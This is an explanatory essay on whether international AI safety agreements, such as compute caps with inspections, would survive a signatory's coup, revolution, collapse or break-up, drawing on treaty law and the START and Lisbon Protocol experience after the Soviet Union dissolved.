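# Would AI Safety Agreements Survive Regime Change, Revolution or State Collapse?

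## What an AI agreement would bind, and how a signatory can fall

An AI safety agreement is a promise between governments to hold back the most powerful artificial intelligence systems, or to slow their development, until people better understand how to control them. As of early December 2026, the US and China had no binding agreement limiting AI development. In September they had agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their leaders also endorsed human control over major military decisions, though according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side explained how that would work. Researchers have drafted agreements that go much further, but most of these would have to run for years, longer than some governments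 last.

Suppose two powers agree to cap, for ten years, the computing power that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI model. Each sends inspectors to the other's data centres. In the fourth year, army officers in one of the two capitals arrest the cabinet, suspend the constitution and announce a new government. The data centres are still running and the foreign inspectors are still in the country. The cap has more than six years left, but the ministers who negotiated it are in prison or abroad. What the other power should expect next depends a good deal on what the cap covered and the kind of overthrow.

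### What the agreement would restrict

The cap in this example limits compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model does well at its tasks. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Data and algorithms matter too, but *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) gives two reasons for starting with compute. First, leading models depend on it, and the amount they need has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, the large clusters of machines that supply it are easier to spot than datasets or algorithms.

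*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes specific thresholds for such a limit. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need no permission. The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

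Nobody can count the FLOP performed in a building from outside it, so the draft also limits who may own the chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster stronger than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used here as a unit of measurement, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴. Getting there much faster would take far more chips, and a large cluster needs a building and a heavy power supply that other governments can find. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is practical because few firms can make them.

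A compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate it would fall by a factor of 81 over four years, so by the time of the coup in the example, a run of little more than 10²² FLOP would achieve what took 10²⁴ on the day of signing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a compute limit alone slows AI development but does not pause it. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, which they concede is normally a bad idea. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. Unlike anything else the agreement restricts, those people could leave the country on their own if its government fell.

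Ten years is a middling term for such a deal. Scher and colleagues envision a halt that could last decades. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its detailed scenarios of AI development, recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China reach agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's study of whether such a pause could hold, Gan (2026) gives the plan's intermediate dates as 2035, when development stops at the level of top human experts, and 2040, when it restarts.

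### Why the checking cannot stop

Some arms-control promises are fulfilled once the weapons are destroyed. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, so Nelson Mandela's government inherited no arsenal when it took office in 1994. But the enriched uranium from the bombs stayed in the country under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These safeguards, the inspections, seals, cameras and accounting that the agency uses to check nuclear material, had to continue through the change of government.

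AI chips are more like the uranium. A model treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, includes a commentary on *Article VII* that gives two options. Either the hardware does not exist, or somebody monitors how its owners use it. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring because people want to keep the AI they already have, but they acknowledge that a government could cheat quickly with the chips still in place. If everyone had scrapped both the chips and the factories, a cheating government might need a decade or more to rebuild. Both points also apply to a government that has just seized power and never intended to keep the promise.

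Monitoring can be simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start on this immediately. The number of sites would also be manageable if, as Rodriguez and Cox report in their summary of an interview with one of Plan A's creators, about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. But inspectors need the host government to let them in.

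Shutting inspectors out also matters more the longer a pause lasts. Gan models two countries that have both paused, with the follower six months behind the leader. The pause freezes their AI capabilities, but each side's compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, while one that began at month 24 would need only 5.74. If a coup kept inspectors out for the first six months of the pause, they would return with about six months left before the follower caught up. If the same thing happened two years in, the follower could reach the frontier before they returned.

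Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed national payoffs, so the exact months deserve little weight. In that scenario, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to one of the two countries after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8. An agreement still in force when a coup came in year four would therefore already depend on cheaper monitoring or faster responses than the model initially assumes. Gan also treats each country as a single player with fixed aims, an assumption that fails in a revolution.

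### How a signatory can fall

Most governments leave office lawfully, and a lawful change of government can end a commitment. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. Treaties usually have a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after a notice period. Article XV of the If Anyone Builds It treaty would require twelve months' notice, while Finke suggests four, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. A limit can also expire without a change of government. New START, the last treaty to cap US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts.

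A break in government means a coup, revolution, collapse or dissolution, but not an election or lawful handover. It comes without a notice period, and the other parties may not know for weeks whom to contact.

In a coup, a small group inside the state, usually soldiers, removes the people at the top. Niger's presidential guard did this in July 2023 when it detained President Mohamed Bazoum. The country's borders did not change, and most civil servants still had their jobs a week later. In a revolution, a mass movement replaces the rules as well as the rulers. In Iran in 1979, protests drove out the shah, and voters approved the constitution of an Islamic republic before the end of the year. Both can bring about regime change, the replacement of the people and rules that govern a state while the state itself continues.

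When a state collapses, its territory loses effective government and no other replaces it, but the state continues to exist in law. After President Siad Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991, armed factions divided Somalia between them, and for years no authority controlled the country. Other governments still treated Somalia as a state.

Dissolution ends the state itself. Czechoslovakia's parliament voted in 1992 to dissolve the federation, and on 1 January 1993 the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced it. The split was peaceful, which shows that a treaty can lose its original signatory without violence. The Soviet Union signed START, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991, but had ceased to exist by the end of December, before the treaty entered into force. Fifteen states stood on its former territory, and other governments accepted one of them, Russia, as the same state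 under a new name.

One kind of break can turn into another. Libya had a revolution in 2011 and two rival governments by 2014. The odds of a break may also change while an AI agreement is in force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, for instance by giving leaders a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. People who owed their position to such systems would be unlikely to honour a cap on them.

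It is hard to say how much of the danger to an AI agreement comes from events like these. Friedman, a critic of Plan A, reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's creators see a roughly 48 percent chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That estimate covers every cause, including a lawful government changing its mind.

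### Three questions for every case

To say that a treaty "survived" the fall of a signatory can mean at least three different things, and the same case can look like a success or a disaster depending on which one the speaker has in mind.

As a rule, a treaty binds the state rather than the particular people who govern it, so the obligation survives a coup. The law is less settled on whether an agreement still binds anyone once the state itself disappears.

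Whether the restraint continues is a separate question, because a government can stay bound by a treaty and cheat, or renounce it and still do what it required. Finke assumes that a great power would keep to a compute limit mainly because breaking it would damage its reputation. That is a weak incentive even in stable times, and a revolution could strengthen or weaken it. The new regime might want recognition and trade badly enough to keep every promise the old one made, or it might see those promises as part of what it fought against. Under Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, each country would regulate its own AI firms while the others verified the results. If the government falls, its regulators may go too, and the firms will still have their chips.

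The physical question is who holds the restricted things and the means of checking them. For an AI agreement, the restricted things are chiefly the covered chips, meaning those the agreement would count, monitor or restrict, and the factories that make them. The means of checking include the cameras, the records of where each chip went, and the inspectors' right of entry. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, no run in the monitored band could begin without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. After a coup in either country, somebody would have to decide whose approval was valid.

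The officers in year four show how far the answers can differ. On their first evening they declare on television that they will honour every treaty, so the legal answer is yes. The next morning they bar the foreign inspectors, citing security. No forbidden training run begins, but only because half the engineers have stopped coming to work and the electricity keeps failing. This restraint has nothing to do with the treaty and may not last through the winter. Meanwhile, the largest cluster of covered chips is in a province whose governor refuses to recognise the officers. The governor's police hold the building, and the cameras inside keep sending pictures to the other power until someone disconnects them.

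Suppose instead that the officers renounce the agreement on the first day and order a crash programme to build the strongest model they can. Finke mentions proposals under which the signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt training by withholding its key. If the two powers had built such locks into their chips before the coup, the officers would consider themselves free of the treaty but would be unable to start training, at least until their engineers found a way around the locks.

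## What international law says when a government falls or a state disappears

The compute cap stays binding after the officers' coup in year four under an old and well-settled rule. A separate and much less settled body of rules covers state succession, in which one state takes over responsibility for a territory's international relations from another. In *State Succession in Treaties*, an entry in the Max Planck encyclopedia of international law, Zimmermann and Devaney (2019) count very few events as succession. They exclude coups, revolutions, military occupations and even the loss of all effective government.

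### When only the government changes

The best-known precedent was a dispute over banknotes and oil, not a treaty. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army and navy to overthrow President Alfredo González. He won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259 and brought in a new constitution. He governed for more than two years before resigning amid unrest and leaving for Europe in August 1919.

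The old constitution then came back, and in August 1920 the restored congress passed a Law of Nullities, which cancelled an issue of currency and every contract the executive had made with private parties under Tinoco. The law hurt two companies with British backing. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in the cancelled notes, and the Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company held the right to look for oil in half the country. Britain took up their claims, and the two governments asked William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States and a former president, to arbitrate. The United Nations later reprinted his decision as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

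Costa Rica argued that Tinoco could not have bound the country, because he had taken power in breach of its 1871 constitution. Taft replied that on this reasoning no revolution could ever produce a government, which is plainly untrue. He looked instead at control, asking whether the new rulers governed, whether people obeyed them, and whether any rival claimed to be the government. Under Tinoco the courts sat, the legislature passed laws, and for two years nobody else in the country claimed authority.

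Costa Rica also pointed out that Britain had never recognised Tinoco. Twenty governments had, but the United States refused to deal with anyone who took power illegally, and its wartime allies followed. Taft accepted that a refusal of recognition can be evidence that a government is not in control. He gave it little weight here because the refusal was based on how Tinoco had taken power.

The ruling rested on an older principle, which Taft quoted from the jurist John Bassett Moore: "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". Taft added that an American court has to apply a statute that repeals a treaty, but an international tribunal would disregard the statute and enforce the treaty. So a decree from the officers abolishing the cap would bind their own courts but not an international tribunal.

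Britain won the argument about continuity but lost on nearly everything else. The Royal Bank had paid out $200,000 as the regime was falling. Half was for Tinoco's trip abroad, and half went to his brother as four years' advance salary and expenses for a legation in Italy. Taft concluded that the bank must have known the money was for two men about to flee, and left it with only a mortgage on the brother's estate. The oil concession failed because it included tax exemptions, which Tinoco's own constitution required the full congress to approve, but only one chamber had voted on it.

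The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules on how treaties begin, operate and end, gives a new regime little room to challenge an AI agreement over flaws in how its predecessor approved it. Under article 46, a state can plead a breach of its own rules on treaty-making only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance.

The principle also binds a government that replaces a usurper. Tinoco was a usurper, and Taft was deciding what the next government had to honour. If the officers in year four signed a looser cap with the other power, a civilian cabinet that returned two years later would inherit that cap.

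Taft's test is hardest to apply where nobody has full control. He applied it to Costa Rica, which had one government at a time. When a country has two rival governments, the state remains a party to its treaties, but other governments have to decide whose signature and whose inspectors to accept. After a state collapses, nobody is left to carry out the obligation. The provincial governor whose police hold the largest cluster of chips in the year-four example is not a party to the agreement and cannot become one unless the province becomes a state.

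### When the state itself changes

Lawyers have proposed two opposite rules for what happens to a state's treaties when new states replace it. Under the continuity rule, the treaties still bind the new states. Under the clean slate rule, each new state may choose which treaties to accept. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) applies each rule to different cases.

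Article 16 gives the clean slate to a "newly independent State", which in the convention means a former colony or other dependent territory. *The Arms Control Obligations of the Former Soviet Union*, a 1993 article by Bunn and Rhinelander, two lawyers who had helped negotiate American arms-control treaties, traces the reasoning to the commission that drafted the rule. The people of a colony normally had no part in the government that signed its treaties, so it would be unfair to hold them to those treaties.

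Article 34 applies the continuity rule to all other new states. When part of a state separates to form a new one, any treaty in force for the old state's whole territory stays in force for the new state, whether or not the old state survives. A treaty that covered only one region continues only for the state that now holds that region. If the old state survives, article 35 keeps it bound in its remaining territory.

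The states concerned can agree to something different. Article 34(2)(b) also makes an exception where applying the treaty to the new state would be incompatible with its object and purpose, or would radically change the conditions for its operation. For example, if a treaty allowed one country a hundred missiles, and that country broke into three states that each claimed a hundred, continuing the treaty unchanged would triple the number it was meant to limit.

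Some obligations attach to land and survive under either rule. Article 11 protects boundaries fixed by treaty. Article 12 protects treaty restrictions on the use of territory that benefit other states, so a promise to keep a border strip free of troops would bind any state that later acquired the strip. Article 12 does not cover foreign military bases, so it does not require a new state to host troops its predecessor invited.

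The convention also limits other ways of binding a new state to existing treaties. Old and new states sometimes sign a devolution agreement, in which the new state takes over the old one's treaties. Under article 8, that agreement alone creates no obligations towards the other parties to those treaties. Under article 9, a unilateral declaration by the new state is not enough either. If a treaty says that any successor state will be a party, article 10 gives that clause effect only once the successor accepts it in writing. This seriously limits any attempt to write an AI agreement that binds states that do not yet exist.

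A larger weakness is that few states have joined the convention. It opened for signature in 1978 and entered into force only on 6 November 1996. The Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, lists 23 parties, not including the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Eleven of the 23 came out of the break-ups of Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. Zimmermann and Devaney think the number is low mainly because the text favours former colonies.

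Even if more states joined the convention, a new state could not have joined before it existed. Article 7 therefore lets it declare, when it joins or later, that the convention's rules apply to its own creation, but they then apply only between it and states that accept the declaration. The Czech Republic and Slovakia both made such declarations years after they separated.

### Whether the continuity rule binds states that never joined

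Article 34 therefore binds the countries that matter most to an AI agreement only if it also reflects customary law. Customary law arises when states consistently follow a practice and believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that have not signed a treaty.

American lawyers have given three different answers on whether a new state inherits its predecessor's treaties. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the State Department's Legal Adviser wrote in a 1980 memorandum that the convention's succession rules were generally regarded as existing custom. In 1987 the *Restatement (Third) of the Foreign Relations Law*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, gave every new state a clean slate, whether or not it had been a colony. Bunn and Rhinelander disagreed with the Restatement, at least for arms control. They thought the Soviet republics were not colonies in the relevant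 sense, noting that Ukraine and Belarus had been founding members of the United Nations.

The third answer came from Edwin Williamson, then Legal Adviser, a few months after the Soviet Union ended. In the speech *Treaty Succession and Related Issues* (Williamson, 1992), he called the law "somewhat unsettled" and placed the precedents on a spectrum. At one end, a state divides into its constituent parts and its treaties mostly continue, as they did when Norway and Sweden separated in 1905. At the other, part of a state breaks away while the rest continues, and the new state mostly starts without the old state's treaties. Panama did so when it left Colombia in 1903, although France disputed this, and Pakistan largely did so in 1947.

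Williamson placed the Soviet case near the first end and announced a presumption that treaties with Washington remained in force for the former republics, apart from the Baltic states. He explained that stability served American interests, especially in arms control, and that the republics had promised to fulfil Soviet treaties. But he also said that the only way to be clear about which agreements survived was to go through them with each republic, case by case. That procedure depends on the new state's cooperation and is of little use if it refuses.

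The speech also shows how much depends on classification. Williamson described the end of the Soviet Union as essentially a complete break-up for the purposes of treaties, but argued that Russia was not a new state and should keep the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council. He had a legal reason for the difference, since membership of an organisation follows its own rules. Still, a government that wanted a different result could have classified the same events the other way.

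The International Court of Justice had a chance to settle the matter in its *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, decided in September 1997. In 1977 Hungary and communist Czechoslovakia had agreed to build and run a system of dams on the Danube together. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing danger to the environment and to Budapest's water supply, and declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute on its own territory and diverted the river that October, two months before it ceased to exist on 31 December.

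Hungary argued that even if it had not validly terminated the treaty, the treaty had lapsed when one of its two parties disappeared. It said no rule of general international law made a new state inherit a bilateral treaty without the other side's agreement. Slovakia replied that article 34 was customary law and that, in any case, the treaty was of the territorial kind that article 12 protects.

The judges declined to decide whether article 34 was customary law, but they held that article 12 was, a point neither side had disputed. The dams stood on specific stretches of the Danube, and the treaty also rearranged an international shipping lane that other countries relied on. The judges therefore found that the treaty created rights and obligations attached to the river, and that it became binding on Slovakia on 1 January 1993.

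The argument for continuity therefore succeeded, but on grounds that would apply to few arms-control treaties. A limit on weapons or training runs governs what people do with movable equipment, which isn't tied to a particular piece of territory.

Zimmermann and Devaney consider it unsettled whether new states automatically inherit their predecessor's treaties. They think the break-ups of Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia lend some support to automatic succession when a state dissolves completely. When part of a state separates and the old state survives, they conclude that practice, including South Sudan's after 2011, is too uneven for article 34 of the 1978 Vienna Convention on treaty succession to count as customary law.

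### Lawful ways out

A new regime that wants to escape the cap will seldom need to argue about any of this. Under article 54 of the 1969 convention, a party may leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty had a twelve-month withdrawal clause, like the one in the If Anyone Builds It treaty, the officers could give notice the day they took power and leave a year later. Until then they would still be bound by the treaty, including its inspections.

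If a treaty has no exit clause, article 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. Hungary tried to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on a joint project on the Danube. Because the treaty had no exit clause and set up a long-term joint investment, the International Court of Justice held that Hungary could end it only on the narrow grounds in the general law of treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention, but the court treats the articles containing those grounds as customary law in many respects, and to that extent they bind the United States too.

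Article 61 lets a party end a treaty on the ground of impossibility if an object that the treaty cannot work without has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. If the loss is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. It cannot rely on a loss that its own breach caused. Governments at the conference that drafted the article rejected a proposal to include serious financial difficulty, so a bankrupt junta could not end the agreement because it could no longer pay for monitoring. It could not rely on the destruction of its data centres either, since a country with no chips can still stay under a cap. The destruction of the monitoring equipment would be a better argument, but the equipment can be replaced.

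Hungary also pleaded necessity, meaning an emergency that excuses a failure to perform. The court answered that necessity can temporarily excuse a state but does not end a treaty. The treaty may lie "dormant" during the emergency, and the duty to comply revives when the emergency ends. If a coup caused a few months of chaos, a compute cap would presumably be treated the same way.

A revolutionary government that wants to leave a treaty might naturally plead a fundamental change of circumstances under article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but the conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A party cannot use the plea against a boundary, or when the change results from its own breach.

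Hungary made this argument after the fall of communism to get out of a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia. It said the treaty had been a vehicle for "socialist integration" and that both countries had since become market economies. The judges agreed that politics had been relevant when the treaty was signed. But the treaty was about electricity, flood control and shipping, and they found that the political conditions were not so closely tied to those aims that their disappearance transformed the remaining obligations. They added that the wording of article 62 allows the argument only in exceptional cases.

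An AI agreement would be somewhat more exposed to this plea than a dam treaty, because its purpose is more political. A regime could argue that the cap rested on a particular relationship between two governments, and that the relationship is over. It would then struggle to meet the last condition, because a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is the same after a coup as before. The plea would be weaker still if the treaty had a clause on what to do after a coup, since nobody could then call the event unforeseen. The judges reasoned similarly about Hungary's environmental concerns, because the 1977 treaty already had articles for adapting to them.

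The plea of fundamental change of circumstances has succeeded in a case where the stable party invoked it. *A. Racke GmbH & Co. v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1998), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities, concerned a German importer of wine from Serbia. A cooperation agreement between the European Economic Community and Yugoslavia had lowered the tariff on such imports. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war and breaking up, the Community's Council suspended the concessions, and Racke challenged the suspension.

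The court upheld the suspension of tariff benefits because peace in Yugoslavia, and institutions able to carry out the agreement across its territory, had been an essential condition of the cooperation. It also accepted that a change of circumstances can justify suspension without making performance impossible. But it asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error, a more lenient test than the one Hungary faced in The Hague. *Racke* would therefore help a power that wanted to suspend its side of a compute deal while its partner was in civil war. It would help the officers much less, since they control their country and merely dislike the terms.

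That power would have a simpler remedy if the officers barred its inspectors. Under article 60, a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other side to suspend or terminate it, and a breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. But the breach must come first. Hungary announced termination in May 1992, five months before Czechoslovakia diverted the river, and the court held that it had acted too early. A government that terminated the cap on the night of the coup because it expected cheating would make the same mistake.

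### A compute treaty whose signatory splits in two

Suppose one of the two powers is a federation that breaks up. The treaty's main terms ban training jobs above 10²⁴ FLOP, limit each power to two million covered chips, let inspectors enter any declared data centre, and have the two powers jointly guard a sealed depot of surplus chips in the east of the federation. After the split, the West has the old capital and the chip factories, while the East has the depot and three quarters of the data centres.

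If other governments accept the West as the continuing state, the same legal person with less territory, it keeps every obligation that does not relate only to the East. Article 34 of the 1978 convention would bind the East too, but the East has not joined the convention, the foreign power probably hasn't either, and the evidence of custom is weakest for this kind of separation. The East could cite the Restatement to claim a clean slate. Most of the chips would then be outside the cap, and no court could decide the question unless the East consented to its jurisdiction.

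If instead the federation dissolves and both halves are new states, the case for continuity is stronger, but the four parts of the treaty do not carry over equally well. The ceiling on training runs carries over easily because it applies to each run wherever it takes place, as do most of the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. The national total is harder to carry over. If each half inherits an allowance of two million chips, the federation's former territory may now hold four million, the sort of result that article 34(2)(b) is meant to prevent. Williamson made a similar exception in 1992 for agreements that allocated quotas on the assumption that the Soviet Union was a single territory. The exception only prevents continuity and includes no formula for dividing the two million, so the three governments would have to negotiate one.

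Inspection rights fall somewhere in between. If the treaty carried over, the East's data centres would be open to foreign inspectors. But a new state would probably want to send its own inspectors to the other power's data centres, and the other power agreed to admit only one team.

The depot has the best chance of surviving a clean slate because it is a fixed, jointly run site whose use the treaty restricts for a foreign state's benefit, and article 12 is customary law. The East could object that the judges in the Danube case also relied on the interests of other countries' shipping, and that sealed chips, unlike a river, can be moved. It might also compare the foreign guards to a military base. The foreign power would have a reasonable case, but it would be unwise to rely on it and leave the chips there.

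Even if the foreign power won the argument about succession, the East could still leave after twelve months' notice, because a successor state that inherits the treaty also inherits its withdrawal clause. A short written acceptance from the East, obtained in the first weeks while the new state still wants recognition and trade, would be more useful to the foreign power than a sound legal opinion on article 34.

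All of this assumes that the treaty was in force when the federation broke up. If the two powers had signed it but not ratified it, a simple coup would leave only a weak obligation. Under article 18 of the 1969 convention, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying it, but can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. A split would leave even less, because article 34 of the 1978 convention carries over only treaties in force. Articles 36 and 37 let successor states join treaties that were not yet in force or only signed, but do not require them to. Those articles cover only multilateral treaties, and if a treaty was meant for a small group, every party must consent to a new member. The foreign power would have to negotiate a bilateral cap again, with two governments. START had been signed but not ratified when the Soviet Union ended, and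 four of the new states had the long-range nuclear weapons it covered on their territory.

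## Soviet strategic nuclear weapons after 1991

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It required each country to cut its long-range nuclear forces within seven years to 1,600 missile launchers and bombers and 6,000 warheads, from more than 2,200 launchers and bombers and more than 10,000 warheads in 1990. It also required the two countries to exchange detailed data and allow inspections on their territory. Less than three weeks after the signing, a group of Soviet officials attempted a coup, which failed but hastened the country's break-up. By the end of December the Soviet Union had dissolved, before either country had ratified the treaty.

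Bunn and Rhinelander estimate that the Soviet Union had about 27,000 deployed nuclear weapons. About 16,000 were tactical weapons, which are short-range and meant for the battlefield. The other 11,000 were strategic weapons that could reach the United States and that START was meant to limit. More than 70 percent of the strategic weapons, or between 7,000 and 8,000, were in Russia, and the rest were in three other new states. The warhead estimates below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*, and most of the other figures come from *The Trilateral Process* (2011), a history by Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine.

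| State | Strategic warheads in 1991 | What carried them | Last warhead left for Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 100 | 81 mobile missiles | November 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 | 104 silo-based missiles, about 40 bombers | 24 April 1995 |
| Ukraine | 1,900 | 176 silo-based missiles, 44 bombers | 31 May 1996 |

Ukraine alone had more strategic warheads than Britain, France and China combined. Russia withdrew the tactical weapons fairly quickly. President Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine stopped the shipments on 12 March 1992, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling what it received. They resumed within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. The last tactical weapons left Ukraine that spring, but removing the strategic weapons took four more years.

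### Why Russia could not be the only heir

Russia immediately sought to take the Soviet Union's place. The other republics backed its claim to the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council, and the other UN members accepted it without amending the Charter, which names the Soviet Union as a permanent member. On 13 January 1992 the Russian foreign ministry asked other governments to regard Russia as the party to every Soviet treaty in force. Two weeks later President Boris Yeltsin repeated the claim for arms control agreements.

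The simplest plan for START would have kept Russia as Washington's only partner, as at the UN. Russia alone would amend the treaty with the United States and exchange ratification documents, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would promise Russia, in a separate agreement, to carry out the treaty on their own territory. When the American negotiator Reginald Bartholomew toured the four capitals in January 1992, he offered this plan alongside another, in which all five states would sign one protocol. Russia preferred the first plan, and the other three strongly preferred the protocol. Washington gave Moscow some time to persuade them, but Moscow could not.

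Ukraine objected to ranking below Russia in its most important dealings with the United States. Its status as a successor state also affected other disputes. Russia was proposing to take on all Soviet foreign debt in return for all Soviet foreign assets, including embassies and gold, and Ukraine opposed this more strongly than any other new state. A treaty that named Russia as the sole successor would have weakened Ukraine's case.

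Under international law, the United States and Russia could not bring Ukraine's 176 silos under START without its consent, because the treaty had not yet entered into force and so fell outside the continuity rule. Bunn and Rhinelander argued that the republics had inherited, at most, a signatory's duty not to undercut the treaty while deciding whether to join.

### The Lisbon Protocol, article by article

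By April 1992 the United States was pressing for the five-party protocol. Ukrainian negotiators objected to its "inequality" because it would leave Russia the only nuclear power among the four former Soviet states. Secretary of State James Baker settled the matter in a difficult telephone call with Ukraine's foreign minister, and the five states signed in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. Atomic Archive's *Lisbon Protocol* reproduces the short text.

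Article I makes Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine successor states of the Soviet Union "in connection with the Treaty" and requires them to assume Soviet obligations under START. The wording gave Ukraine the recognition it wanted without conceding anything about gold or embassies. According to Pifer, no other legal document records Russia's acceptance of Ukraine as a successor.

Article II of the Lisbon Protocol leaves the four successor states to agree among themselves how to stay within the limits, how to let inspectors work on equal terms everywhere, and how to share the costs. It contains no numbers, so the Americans did not have to negotiate who could keep what.

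Article III defined "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", for START's purposes, as the four states, and "national territory" as their combined territories. The Soviet ceiling of 6,000 warheads therefore applied to the four states together. If the imaginary federation split, a similar clause would keep a single two-million-chip limit for all its successors combined. Article III also required each state to give American inspectors a line to the US embassy in its own capital, and made English and Russian the working languages.

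Under article IV, all four states were to send representatives to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, on a basis to be worked out later. The parties were to settle disputes about compliance in this commission.

Article V of the Lisbon Protocol requires Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". START alone could not have disarmed them, because it required its parties to eliminate launchers and bombers above its limits but not to destroy the warheads. Joining the NPT meant giving up the warheads too, but Article V set no date. The leaders of the three states promised in letters to Bush to eliminate all strategic weapons on their territory within START's seven-year reduction period. For Ukraine, this was later than the end of 1994, the deadline it had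 agreed with the other republics in December 1991.

Under Article VI, START could enter into force only once all four had exchanged ratification documents with the United States, so the slowest party could hold up everyone else. Russia's parliament made delay more likely in November 1992 by refusing to allow the exchange until the other three had joined the NPT. Kazakhstan had ratified START in July 1992 and Belarus did so in February 1993. The treaty, which was mainly about American and Russian missiles, was then held up for almost two more years until the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, had held the necessary votes.

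### Why the NPT had room for one nuclear heir

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Russia took the Soviet Union's place without any amendment to the treaty, and the other members accepted this.

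Ukraine could make a superficially similar claim. Unlike START, the NPT had been in force throughout Soviet territory, so the continuity rule seemed to pass on the Soviet Union's nuclear status along with its duties. Bunn and Rhinelander replied that the rule does not apply where succession would defeat a treaty's purpose. The NPT was meant to hold the number of nuclear states at five, and four Soviet successors would have raised it to eight. To join, a new member also had to deposit a document with the United States, Russia or Britain, any of which could refuse one from a state that claimed nuclear status.

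Many Ukrainian deputies argued that Ukraine could not promise to eliminate weapons it did not own, and that it did own them as a successor to the Soviet Union. Some officials wanted a temporary nuclear status, which the NPT does not offer. In January 1993 Ukraine even ratified a 1983 convention on how successor states divide property. The convention was not in force, and only Estonia had also ratified it. Russian diplomats replied that an owner of nuclear weapons could not join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, so the claim would keep Ukraine out altogether. The Americans mostly avoided the question of who owned the bombs, but they held that Ukraine was entitled to the economic value of the uranium inside them. This distinction later made a sale possible.

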